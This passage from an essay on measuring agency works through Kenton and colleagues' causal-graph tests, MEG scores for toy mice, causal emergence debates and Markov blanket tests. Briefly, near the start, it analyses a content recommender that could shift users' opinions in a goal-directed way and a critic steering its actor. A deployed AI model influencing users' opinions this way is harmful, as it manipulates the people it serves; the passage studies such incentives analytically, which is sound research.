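They reject a third diagram that looks just as reasonable. It contains all the variables but treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the critic's environment. Researchers use such diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to control, and a variable qualifies only if it lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a utility. In this diagram, the path from the critic's decision to its utility does not pass through the state or the reward, so the analysis implies that the system isn't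 trying to influence either, although training produces an actor that steers both. The critic influences the actor by shaping its decision rule, which the ordinary arrows don't show.

The diagram lists the right variables but mislabels the actor's choice as an ordinary event. Anyone who runs the experiments will find that the actor's rule adapts. Two modelers who disagree about this diagram can therefore resolve their disagreement by experiment, whereas the modelers who count two agents and one agent have no disagreement to resolve.

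A similar mistake can make a content recommender look safe. An earlier proposal tried to remove the incentive to shift users' opinions by rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The diagram for this proposal shows no incentive to influence opinions. But if engineers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the recommender would then be influencing its users in a goal-directed way. They conclude that such an analysis is reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming arrows.

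Kenton and colleagues' algorithms sometimes miscount agents. They count a human and an assistant robot that share one utility variable as a single agent, because they group decisions by the utilities those decisions serve. Kenton and colleagues treat this as an error to correct in later work.

### The target variables of MEG

MacDermott and colleagues object that this definition doesn't determine which variables are mechanisms. One can draw the same causal model of the mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithms find an agent only in the version that has them. Repeated games partly answer this objection, because a mechanism is then something the experimenter changes across all the games, but they help less with a system that acts only once.

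MEG scores how much better than chance a goal predicts a policy. The modeler names the candidate decisions and the target variables but doesn't need to include mechanism variables. MEG is then calculated over every utility function on the targets. For example, suppose two mice can both see which side the cheese is on, and each side is equally likely. One mouse always goes to the cheese and the other always goes left. Their scores, calculated from the definition of MEG, depend on which variable the modeler chooses as the target.

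| Target variables | Mouse that goes to the cheese (nats) | Mouse that always goes left (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it gets the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Direction, left or right | 0 | 0.69 |
| Direction and side of the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The last row shows a general problem. If the goal class is rich enough, it contains a goal tailored to each deterministic policy, so every such policy gets the maximum score toward its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would therefore reveal little. If a model chooses among 50,000 possible tokens (words or pieces of words) and always gives the same 100-token reply to a prompt, it scores about 1,080 nats toward producing that reply, whatever the reply is.

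The opposite mistake is to leave out a variable that matters. Suppose a mouse always runs away from a cat, which is equally likely to be on either side regardless of where the cheese is. If the log records only the cheese, the mouse appears to move at random and scores 0. If the log includes the cat, and meeting the cat is the target, the mouse scores 0.69. The missing variable can also be another agent. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese, one of which might bluff by moving away from it. A model without the competitor would count that move as an error.

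MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as measuring how much evidence a set of variables provides about a policy's goal-directedness. A low score may mean only that the modeler chose the wrong variables. Adding target variables can never lower the score, but it doesn't solve the problem in general, because a set that includes the actions and the situations gives every deterministic policy the maximum score. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem in their tests of language models because each task has a return variable that fixes the target in advance.

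A theorem about what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals reduces the danger of missing a distant goal. Let D be the decisions, T the distant target and M a set of variables in between. If the causal graph makes D and T independent once M is known, then

MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_M(D).

The proof translates each utility function over T into one over M. If U(t) is the utility of outcome t, define

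U′(m) = sum over t of P(t | m) × U(t).

Since P(t | m) doesn't depend on the policy, every policy has the same expected utility under U′ as under U. The two utility functions therefore have the same most random policies and give the same predictions. The goal class over M includes every U′ of this kind, so the highest score over M is at least the highest score over T.

Suppose a mouse wants to be well fed tomorrow, which has a probability of 0.9 if it gets the cheese and 0.2 if it doesn't. The translated utilities are then 0.9 for getting the cheese and 0.2 for missing it. If the mouse goes to the cheese four times in five, it scores 0.19 nats whether the target is being well fed tomorrow or getting the cheese, so an observer can measure its goal-directedness without waiting until tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues say that an agent that is goal-directed toward next week must also be goal-directed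 toward tomorrow.

The condition on M is hard to meet. Suppose someone poisons the cheese half the time, and the mouse can smell the poison. The mouse goes to the cheese when it is safe and away from it when it is poisoned. Its score toward staying healthy is 0.69, but its score toward getting the cheese is 0. The theorem doesn't apply when M contains only the cheese, because the poison affects both the mouse's decision and its health. The modeler would have to add the poison to M.

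The inequality also works in only one direction, so a high score toward the cheese doesn't show that the mouse wants anything beyond it. For a single decision, if M is the action together with the situation, every deterministic policy has the maximum score. High scores are therefore easier to get, and mean less, when the target is close to the action.

### What makes a variable a good one

Kenton and colleagues recommend that variables represent things the modeler is concerned with, and that it be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable and its mechanism. They also recommend that a variable's values cover all possible outcomes without overlapping, and that different variables be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. A model with separate variables for "gets the cheese" and "misses the cheese" breaks this last rule, so Algorithm 1 could not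 hold one fixed while varying the other.

All three lists for the thermometer can satisfy these requirements, as can both accurate descriptions of the actor and critic. The requirements rule out defective lists, but the choice among the rest depends on what the modeler is concerned with.

Philosophers have a similar debate about causal variables in general. Much of it concerns interventionism, James Woodward's account, on which X causes Y if, roughly, some possible intervention on X would change Y. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* discusses a constraint that Woodward and several statisticians have adopted, under which a variable can be a cause only if interventions on it are well defined.

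The standard counterexample is total cholesterol. The online essay *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* explains that this total is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Studies that raise total cholesterol can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they raise LDL or HDL. A test for agency could fail in the same way. Suppose a model records only the total weight of food on each side of the board, and the mouse likes cheese but ignores grain. If an experimenter moves ten grams of food to the left, whether the mouse adapts depends on whether that food is cheese or grain.

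This constraint is often hard to satisfy. In *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*, Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) argue that variables in real data often have no well-defined interventions, although standard methods for discovering causes assume one for every variable. Kenton and colleagues' method needs interventions on the mechanisms as well as on the variables. They give a user's preferences as an example of a variable worth including, but it is far from clear how an experimenter would set those to a chosen value. Soares and colleagues define interventions only on the treatment they are studying. An agency test could similarly intervene only on things that engineers can change, such as the reward used in training, but it might then miss goals that concern anything else.

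More than one set of variables may be acceptable even when the interventions are well defined. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, builds on a result of Spirtes that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well. This suggests that there is no single correct set. Eberhardt extends the result to linear models in general and asks whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help to choose between the sets.

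For example, a log of the two mice can record their direction as "left or right" or as "toward or away from the cheese", and anyone who knows which side the cheese is on can convert one into the other. If the target is the direction alone, changing from "left or right" to "toward or away" swaps the mice's scores, so the cheese-seeker gets 0.69 and the other mouse gets 0. An experimenter can intervene on either variable by turning the mouse around, so the ability to intervene doesn't determine which one to use. Simplicity doesn't determine it in advance either, because "toward or away" gives the simpler description of the cheese-seeker and "left or right" gives the simpler description of the other mouse.

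Critics of interventionism think it offers no way to choose variables. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that it either gives us no reason to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or leads us to explanations so high-level that they are almost empty. The essay *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* argues that defining the variables is a subjective step that comes before causal inference, and that the formalism cannot validate it.

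That is true of Algorithms 1 and 2, which start from a finished list of variables. But an interventionist can reply that once someone states a purpose, the system determines which variables serve that purpose. For example, if engineers want to predict how a trained system will change when they change its reward, a list that omits the reward is a bad one regardless of anyone's preferences.

Interventionists have also tried to remove the dependence on a list of variables by calling X a cause of Y outright if it is a cause relative to at least one list. An analogous rule for agency would count a system as an agent if it is one relative to at least one acceptable list. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, this rule would still exclude the rock that blocks a pipe, because the rock does not adapt for the sake of the flow on any list. Applied to MEG, the rule would give every deterministic policy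 the maximum score, because the modeler can always choose the system's own actions and situations as the target.

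## How finely behavior is recorded, and at what level

Two modelers can agree on the list of variables but disagree about how many values each variable takes. One log of the mouse's moves might record which of four directions it took, while another records only whether it moved toward the cheese. A measure that compares behavior with random choice can give the same mouse different scores on the two logs. Switching logs can also reverse the ranking of two mice, or change whether the measure classifies a mouse as seeking the cheese or avoiding it.

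### Four directions or two

The mouse starts on an open board with cheese on one of the four neighboring squares. It sees the cheese and makes one move, so exactly one of its four options succeeds. The table gives its MEG for the goal of getting the cheese. These scores were calculated here from the definition and do not appear in the paper by MacDermott and colleagues.

| Probability of moving toward the cheese | Four directions recorded (nats) | "Toward" or "not" recorded (nats) |
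|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 (avoiding) |
| 0.4 | 0.05 (seeking) | 0.02 (avoiding) |
| 0.5 | 0.14 (seeking) | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 (seeking) | 0.19 (seeking) |
| 1 | 1.39 (seeking) | 0.69 (seeking) |

The mouse that moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8 scores more than three times as high on the fine record as on the coarse one. Some of this difference comes from the maximum score, which is ln 4 with four directions and ln 2 with two. MacDermott and colleagues accept a higher maximum for larger decision problems, because these offer more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. Here the decision problem is the same and only the record has changed. The scores still differ after each is divided by its maximum, at 0.48 for the fine record and 0.28 for the coarse one.

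If a mouse moves toward the cheese with probability 0.4, the goal we infer depends on how finely we record its movement. With four directions, chance is 0.25, so the mouse does better than chance and the best-fitting hypothesis is that it wants the cheese. If we record only two categories, chance rises to 0.5 and the best-fitting hypothesis becomes that it avoids the cheese, since it now does worse than chance.

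The ranking of the mice also changes. A mouse that picks one of the four directions at random correctly scores 0 on the fine record. On the coarse record it scores 0.13, which is more than the 0.4 mouse and more than a mouse that finds the cheese twice as often as chance. If the modeler adopts the optional minus sign for policies that do worse than random, the random mouse scores −0.13, as if it disliked cheese, even though it has no preference.

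### The hidden change of baseline

All these changes have one cause. Let p be the probability that the mouse moves toward the cheese, and let q be the share of the recorded options that count as moving toward it. Then

MEG = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The score is zero when p equals q. MEG's baseline spreads probability evenly over the options the record distinguishes, so q is 1/4 for the fine record and 1/2 for the coarse one. A uniform baseline does not stay uniform when categories merge. A mouse that picks evenly among four directions falls in the category "not" three times out of four, but the coarse baseline gives that category a probability of only 1/2.

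The number of categories therefore matters less than how the modeler divides them between success and failure. Suppose the log records whether the mouse walks, trots or runs, but only when it moves toward the cheese. The log now has six categories, three of which count as success, so q is again 1/2 and the score of the 0.8 mouse falls back to 0.19, the same as with the crudest log.

The modeler can fix this by merging the baseline along with the record. With the same coarse categories but a baseline of 1/4 for "toward" and 3/4 for "not", every score in the right-hand column equals the one on its left. Merging then loses nothing, because the three wrong directions all have the same result, a missed cheese. In general, when the baseline is merged too, a coarser record can never provide more evidence against chance than a finer one, and it provides less if merging removes a difference that matters.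 This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory.

The repair needs a baseline. In a board game, the rules provide one by listing the legal moves, but an animal in a field has no such list. Suppose a log recorded the mouse's muscle contractions, and only one pattern in a million carried it toward the cheese. If the baseline treated every pattern as equally likely, the 0.8 mouse would score about 10.6 nats. Most of that score would reflect the mouse's ability to walk, since a creature that twitched at random would hardly ever reach a neighboring square. If the log instead recorded only the four directions of movement, the baseline would be a creature that walks competently but doesn't care where it goes. This seems the better comparison for asking whether the mouse wants cheese, while the twitching creature would be relevant to studying how it learned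 to walk. If a modeler describes the goal-free creature explicitly, instead of just calling for "random" behavior, readers can check which comparison a score is based on.

How finely time is divided has the same effect. Suppose the cheese is three steps away along a corridor, and the mouse can step left or right but has time for only three steps. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 3 × ln 2, or 2.08 nats, if each step counts as a decision, but only 0.69 nats if the whole trip counts as one choice between left and right. The scores differ because the baseline mouse in the first case tosses a coin at each step and reaches the cheese on one trip in eight on average, while in the second it tosses a coin once, keeps going in that direction, and reaches the cheese half the time.

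How finely behavior is recorded also affects measures that use priors. In the agent-device test of Orseau and colleagues, the device mixture gives six identical moves in one context a probability of 1/84. Suppose all six were the best moves toward a known goal. An agent with that goal and an unknown error rate gives them a probability of 1/7, which favors the agent hypothesis by 2.5 nats. If the log records only "toward" or "not", the device mixture divides its probability between two options, and six "toward" entries have a probability of 1/7 under both hypotheses. The difference disappears because "toward" is defined by the goal, so a device that merely repeats "toward" also pursues the goal.

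### Searching for the level with the highest score

In the mouse example, the modeler chooses the grain in advance. Some researchers instead compute a score at every level of description and choose the level with the highest score. The best-known proposal of this kind is the theory of causal emergence, which Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced in 2013. It compares a microscale, the most detailed description of a system, with macroscales that merge some of its states.

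The score is effective information (EI), which measures how much difference it makes to a system's future which state an experimenter puts it in. The experimenter sets the system to each of its n states equally often and records the next state. Then

EI = (1/n) × sum over states s of D(next state after setting s ‖ next state averaged over all settings).

D is the relative entropy, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions, measured here in bits. EI ranges from zero, when all states have the same effects, to log₂ n, when each state leads to a different successor.

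Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with four states. Each of the first three moves to any of those three with probability 1/3. The fourth always stays where it is. Averaged over all settings, each state comes next a quarter of the time. Setting one of the shuffling states raises the probability of its possible successors from 1/4 to 1/3, which contributes log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Setting the fourth state raises the probability of its successor from 1/4 to 1, which contributes 2 bits. The average is

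EI = (3 × 0.415 + 2) / 4 = 0.81 bits.

Merging the three shuffling states leaves two states, each of which always leads back to itself. Setting the system to either one raises the probability that it will be in that state at the next step from 1/2 to 1, so EI is 1 bit. Hoel calls an increase in EI from merging states causal emergence.

He explains the increase by writing EI as the product of size, which is log₂ n for n states, and effectiveness, which is the fraction of that size the system uses to turn different interventions into different effects. Merging halves the size from 2 bits to 1, but raises the effectiveness from 0.41 to 1. Merging can also raise EI in a system without noise. In one such network of six logic gates, EI is only 2.43 bits because many states lead to the same successor, but a description that merges the network's states into eight has an EI of 3 bits.

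Merging states can raise or lower EI. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, a 2023 survey of the field, describes a small network with an EI of 1.15 bits. Merging its states one way raises this to 1.55 bits, and merging them another way lowers it to 0.18. The number of possible groupings to search for the best level grows quickly, from 15 for four states to 4,140 for eight. The modeler can also raise EI by leaving states out. In another of Hoel's examples, a chain of eight states has an EI of 0.63 bits, which rises to 1 bit when the random states are left out of the model.

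### The weights on the interventions

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson traced the advantage of the merged description to "a normalization issue". His example, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, is a system in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1, and state 8 leads to itself. EI is about 0.54 bits for the eight states and 1 bit for two groups, one containing states 1 to 7 and the other containing state 8. But the two calculations use different starting probabilities. The system begins in the larger group seven times out of eight when the eight states are equally likely, but half the time when the two groups are equally likely.

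Applying the same idea to the four-state example gives the figures below. Each row uses one set of weights at both levels.

| How often the experimenter sets each state | Information at the micro level (bits) | Information at the macro level (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The theory compares 0.81 at the micro level in the top row with 1 at the macro level in the bottom row. Within either row, merging states doesn't change the value. The baseline shifts, as it did for the mouse, because a uniform distribution over four states does not become uniform over two groups. As Aaronson points out, anyone who knows the microstate can work out the macrostate, so the micro level always provides at least as much information when the weights match.

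The micro score also depends on how finely the modeler divides the noise. If 999 states shuffle among themselves and one stays put, micro-level EI drops to about 0.011 bits, even though the contrast between shuffling and staying put hasn't changed. The merged description still has 1 bit.

Hoel bases his defense on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. A noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate of information it can carry when the sender chooses how often to use each input. In the four-state example, the first three states get scrambled, so a sender who treats all four as separate messages makes errors. The sender can avoid these errors by using any of the first three for "0" and the fourth for "1". Hoel argues that a macroscale works like an error-correcting code, and that finding the right one reveals how much causal capacity a system has.

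Channel capacity is a property of the transition probabilities. It doesn't depend on the observer's choice of weights, because it is defined as a maximum over all of them. For the four states it is 1 bit, and the bottom row of the table shows that the micro description also reaches this capacity with the right weights. Capacity therefore gives no reason to prefer the macro level. In their critique *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) add that capacity describes how a sender ought to use a channel, not how anyone actually uses it. They conclude that Hoel's theory identifies potential emergence, and that whether a system actually exhibits it is an empirical question.

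Hoel anticipated part of this objection. He suggests that nature may drive a system with certain inputs more often than others, so that some systems are naturally macroscale. The weights would then be measurable rather than set by convention. For the mouse, an observer could count how often it meets each situation. But such counts could favor any weights, and with the same counts at both levels, the micro description would again provide at least as much information. Hoel also answered Aaronson in *A primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, attributing the criticism to a misunderstanding of the theory. Aaronson maintained that the macro weights must come from the micro ones.

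### Merging states that behave differently

In the examples so far, the merged states had identical effects. EI can also favor merging states whose effects differ, which is harder to defend. Eberhardt and Lee give an example with three states.

| Current state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

EI is 0.6787 bits for the three states and 0.6788 bits after merging states 1 and 2, so the theory selects the merged description by 0.0001 bits. If the first row changes to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, EI is 0.761 bits for three states and 0.758 bits for two. The theory then selects the three-state description, even though states 1 and 2 still resemble each other more than either resembles state 3.

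When both levels use matching weights, merging states 1 and 2 lowers the measure. Setting each of the original three states equally often gives 0.68 bits at the micro level and 0.58 at the macro level. The merged description is also ambiguous, like total cholesterol in the debate about causal variables. If an experimenter puts the system "in state 1 or 2", it moves to state 3 with probability 0.2 or 0.1, depending on which state she used. Hoel's definition avoids the ambiguity by averaging over the two states with equal weight, which gives 0.15.

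Eberhardt and Lee call this averaging ad hoc. Setting a thermostat to 80 degrees produces one particular arrangement of gas molecules, not an even mixture of all the arrangements with that temperature, some of which are very uneven. They concede that an average might represent an investigator's uncertainty about which microstate an intervention will produce. But an investigator who knows the field could then have good reasons to weight the microstates unequally, and a system would have a set of admissible macro descriptions instead of one. Equal weighting is still common. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), for example, defines an intervention on a merged state by spreading probability evenly over the states inside it.

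They also show that the selected level can depend on how often someone measures the system. In another three-state example, each state has these successors.

| Current state | Next is 1 | Next is 2 | Next is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

An observer who records every step of a three-state process finds that EI is highest when states 1 and 2 are merged. Calculated over two steps, her two-state model has an EI of 0.0488 bits. An observer who records only every other step finds that EI is highest, at 0.0524 bits, when all three states are kept separate. The two observers therefore disagree about how many states the same process has at the level with the highest EI. Eberhardt and Lee report that most systems produce such disagreements, and argue that a macro description should not depend on the sampling rate.

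Stricter rules for merging can exclude some of these cases. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) accepts a merger only if the merged description nearly reproduces the system's dynamics and a merged state can stand in well enough for the states it summarizes. The four-state example meets the first condition exactly, because all three shuffling states always stay in their group. In the example with the tiny increase in EI, states 1 and 2 leave their group at different rates, so the merger would fail a rule requiring exact agreement. The modeler again chooses how large a discrepancy to tolerate.

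Eberhardt and Lee prefer to drop the weights and merge causes only if their effects are the same or nearly the same. How finely a cause should be described then depends on how finely the effect is described. Predicting exactly where a soccer ball will enter the goal requires a precise description of the kick, but a goalkeeper who only needs to know whether the ball will go left or right can use a coarse one. Hoel's original theory cannot make this distinction because it merges causes and effects in the same way.

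Their rule supports the coarse record of the mouse's moves if the effect of interest is whether the mouse gets the cheese, because the three wrong directions all have the same effect and should be grouped. If someone also wants to know where the mouse will be next, those directions have different effects and must be recorded separately. Once the modeler has chosen the effect of interest, facts about the board determine which moves may be merged.

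### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel (2025) revises the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepting that it should not depend on uniform weights. He replaces EI with two simpler quantities, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency is the probability that a cause brings about its effect. Necessity is one minus the probability that the effect occurs without that cause. A macroscale contributes to a system's causal workings if it raises their combined value.

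His example is a thermostat in a room. The exact positions and speeds of all the air molecules are sufficient to produce a reading of 20 degrees, but they aren't necessary, because countless other arrangements would produce it too. The temperature of the room is both sufficient and necessary for that reading.

The new theory also has an information-theoretic version, which divides the information by log₂ n and so removes the size term from EI. Hoel still recommends uniform weights at each level. He argues that if macro weights had to come from the micro level, measuring the connection between a light switch and a bulb would require counting their atoms. This is a fair objection to starting from equally likely atomic states, but one can instead give "on" and "off" equal weights and divide each weight among the corresponding atomic states in any way. The micro description will still provide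 at least as much information as the macro description.

Hoel reports that the gains at the macro level no longer depend on uniform weights, and that they can appear even when states are weighted by how often the system visits them on its own. *Consilience in Causation* finds causal emergence across many independently proposed measures of causation. A system from Hoel's paper shows where this robustness comes from. It has eight states in two groups of four, and each state moves to any member of its own group with equal probability. Uniform weights over the eight states match uniform weights over the two groups, and both levels provide exactly 1 bit, so EI shows no emergence. Hoel regards this as a failure of the old theory, because the groups are so obvious. The new score divides the 1 bit by log₂ 8 at the micro level and by log₂ 2 at the macro level, which gives 0.33 and 1, so the whole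 gain of 0.67 comes from the division.

Dividing by the number of recorded states makes the score sensitive to grain in another way. The micro score is about 0.001 in the system with 999 shuffling states and one fixed state, compared with 0.41 when only three states shuffle. The corresponding correction for MEG, dividing by the maximum score, did not make the mouse's two records agree either.

The division may still be appropriate for Hoel's question. Aaronson asks how much the present state tells an observer about the future, while Hoel asks how tightly each cause is linked to an effect at the same level. In the system with two groups, a single state leads to a particular successor only one time in four, whereas a group always leads to itself. If an observer merges only the effects, each state is already certain to lead to its group. But several states lead to the same group, so none of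 them is necessary, and merging them into one cause adds that necessity. The macro description therefore omits details that make no difference to the merged effect. This is true whatever weights the experimenter uses, but it only shows which details are relevant and doesn't give the macro level any causal power that the micro level lacks.

The revised theory also requires choosing a path through the levels. In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) divides the credit among several levels by following a path that starts with the full set of states and merges a few more at each step. He then measures how evenly the gains are spread along the path. One example system scores 1.67 bits because most of its gain comes at the last step, while a similar system with intermediate structure scores 2.56 (2.07 in the preprint). By default, the path is the longest one through valid mergers to the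 highest-scoring level. Hoel lists the reliance on a single path as a limitation, since a system can have many paths whose levels do not fit into one sequence.

### Whether agents appear only at the macro level

In his essay *Agent Above, Atom Below*, Hoel applies the original theory to agents. He argues that agents and their goals causally emerge from microscopic physics, and that modeling an agent atom by atom always means fitting the wrong causal model. In Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), he describes causal emergence as a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real".

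EI does not select the level at which agents exist, so a modeler still has to choose the grain. It is calculated from the probabilities of moving from one state to another and includes no goals. The four-state system has a preferred macro level with the maximum score for two states, but nobody would call it an agent. A high score for a description that mentions a mouse and its cheese would show that these are reliable causes and effects. Testing whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese would still require a measure such as MEG.

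MEG also allows agents below the macro level. If the baseline's directions are merged along with those in the record, the mouse's score for getting the cheese is the same with four directions as with two. The score would also be the same with muscle contractions if the baseline were still a creature that walks in random directions. The coarse description is more practical because a modeler can observe directions and compute predictions from them, which may be impossible with muscles and is certainly impossible with atoms.

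Critics of causal emergence accept that higher-level explanations are useful. Aaronson says he scratched his nose because it itched, not because of the Standard Model of particle physics. He also holds that the laws governing his particles fully determine what his nose does, or at least the probabilities, and he sees no conflict between the two statements.

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst reaches a similar conclusion in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020). He notes that no one can intervene on a macrostate without also changing the microstates that make it up. So when EI rises after a merger, only the description has changed. He concludes that the emergence is epistemic, meaning that the coarser description helps people understand the system better without adding new causal powers to it. He still values EI as a formal way to find systems for which a coarse description is more informative,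 relative to what people want to know.

An interventionist might reply that a causal power is just reliable control over an effect. Dewhurst acknowledges that someone who accepts this view could count the emergence as real in a modest sense. The dispute about whether agents "really" exist at the macro level is then mostly about causation. The dispute about weights remains, because it concerns whether a particular number supports the claim.

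### Averages whose causal direction depends on the experimenter

Merging variables can also make the direction of causation depend on who is experimenting. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) describes four variables in which X₁ determines Y₁, and Y₂ determines X₂. If a modeler records only the average of the two X variables and the average of the two Y variables, the causal direction between the averages is no longer fixed.

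An experimenter who can change only X₁ and Y₁ finds that raising average X raises average Y, but raising average Y does not change average X. She concludes that X causes Y. Another experimenter, who can change only X₂ and Y₂, finds the opposite and concludes that Y causes X. Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that the causal direction between the averages depends on which actions are available as well as on the system.

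An experimenter who can change both X variables has a further problem. In each row below, the experimenter raises average X by 1, and the changes in average Y follow from the rule that Y₁ equals X₁.

| Change in X₁ | Change in X₂ | Change in average Y |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | +2 | 0 |
| +4 | −2 | +2 |
| −2 | +4 | −1 |

When X and Y are both averages, the same change in X can raise Y, lower it or leave it unchanged. The effect of X on Y therefore has no definite value until someone specifies how to change X.

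The level at which behavior is recorded matters for definitions of agency that use interventions. Suppose there are two mice and two pieces of cheese. The first mouse follows the first piece wherever an experimenter puts it. The second piece is tied to the second mouse by a string and goes wherever that mouse goes. If the log contains only the average positions of the mice and of the cheese, an experimenter who can move only the first piece will find that the mice follow the cheese, while one who can move only the second mouse will find the reverse. A procedure like Kenton and colleagues', which labels decisions and utilities by testing which variables respond to which, could then give the two experimenters different labels.

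Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose including the available actions in the definition of causation. The modeler first lists the elementary actions. X then causes Y if every action on the list either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X alone and changes that relation. In their example, a player has an urn of red and blue balls and can swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, or add or remove red balls. The relation between the two numbers is their total. Swaps change the number of blue balls but not the total, while adding or removing a red ball changes the total but not the number of blue balls. By this definition, the number of blue balls causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the direction would be reversed.

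For a given list of actions, experimenters cannot choose the causal direction. In a statistical version of the definition, Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove under mild conditions that if an action directly changes only how often each value of the cause occurs, it must also change both the distribution of the effect and the probability of the cause given the effect. The same action therefore cannot support both directions. Two experimenters who disagree about the averages can compare their lists of actions to see why. With the mice, they can also record the four positions separately, and will then agree that one mouse follows its cheese and the other drags its cheese along.

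## Where the line between system and environment is drawn

The two experimenters who averaged the data from their mice disagreed about which events follow which, but both knew which log entries described the mouse and which described the cheese. Some measures try to find this boundary between system and environment from the data, most of them by looking for a Markov blanket.

### A blanket in two bits

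Let X be the state of the inside, Y the state of the outside and B the variables proposed as the blanket. The standard test, which Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, also use, is the conditional mutual information

I(X; Y | B) = sum over x, b, y of p(x, b, y) × log [ p(x, y | b) / (p(x | b) × p(y | b)) ].

This is how much someone who already knows B can still learn about one side from the other. B is a Markov blanket exactly when this amount is zero.

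Suppose a system's surface has two bits, each set by a separate coin toss, and the inside and the outside both copy the first bit.

| What the modeler records of the surface | Leftover dependence (bits) |
|---|---|
| Both bits | 0 |
| Only the first bit | 0 |
| Only the second bit | 1 |
| Only whether the two bits are equal | 1 |

A modeler who records only the second bit finds no blanket, while one who records both finds a perfect one.

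Recording more variables does not always help. Suppose instead that the inside and the outside are separate fair coin tosses, and the surface shows only whether they match. The two tosses are independent, but anyone who knows the surface and the inside can work out the outside. Conditioning on the surface therefore raises the leftover dependence from 0 bits to 1. Statisticians call a joint effect of two causes a collider, and adding one to the record can destroy a Markov blanket.

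### A test on self-replicating spots

Much of the interest in blankets comes from the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. According to this theory, blankets arise wherever things affect only their near neighbors. Under further conditions, one can describe the inside of a blanket as inferring the state of the outside.

Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested the blanket condition on a simulation of two chemicals that react and diffuse, forming spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. Pearson summarized the inside of each spot by the average concentration of the other chemical in its core, and the outside by the average in a ring around it. The proposed blanket was the net flow of both chemicals across the spot's edge.

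| What is recorded at the edge | Leftover dependence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of both chemicals | 0.130 |
| Concentration of both chemicals | 0.061 |

Recording the flow increased the dependence between the two sides. Pearson attributes this to the flow being a collider, because it depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. In a simpler test based on linear correlations, the flow instead removed about 38 percent of the variance that the two sides shared. The choice of statistic therefore affected whether the flow seemed to separate the two sides.

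Pearson kept the flow as the official candidate, arguing that switching to whichever variable looks best would fit the boundary to the result. The boundary's thickness also matters. Most of the dependence lies within about one spot radius of the edge, and a band that thick in the surrounding field does separate the spot from everything beyond it. But any field with short-range effects would contain such a band, so Pearson does not count it as evidence of inference.

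### Cut-offs, clocks and histories

Measured dependence is almost never exactly zero, and with nearly 100,000 observations a significance test will reject almost any proposed blanket. The modeler therefore needs a cut-off for "nearly zero". With a cut-off of 0.05 nats, all three rows of the table fail. With 0.1, the concentrations pass and the flow fails, but recording nothing also passes. A sensible cut-off has to account for how much dependence there was to remove.

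The time scale also matters. Suppose the surface is a single bit that flips with probability 0.01 at each step, and the inside and the outside both copy it one step late. The surface's current bit usually, but not always, matches the one they copied, so conditioning on it leaves 0.08 bits of dependence between the inside and the outside. If the copies are ten steps late, 0.44 bits remain.

A blanket at one moment therefore works best when the surface changes more slowly than the two sides. Friston's criteria include a requirement of this kind. In Pearson's simulation, the flows of the two chemicals kept their values for about 61 and 58 time units, compared with 48 for the inside of a spot and 62 for the outside. The flows changed more slowly than the inside but not more slowly than the outside, so Pearson left open whether the strict requirement was met.

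An observer who records the surface's whole history can look up the bit that both sides copied, and the leftover dependence disappears. Sakthivadivel (2026), in *The nonequilibrium statistical mechanics of Markov interacting particles*, points out that independence at one moment is not equivalent to independence over whole histories. The two sides can also be independent at every moment but dependent over their histories. This happens if the inside tosses a new coin at each step and the outside repeats the inside's previous toss through a hidden channel, so that their histories share about one bit per step.

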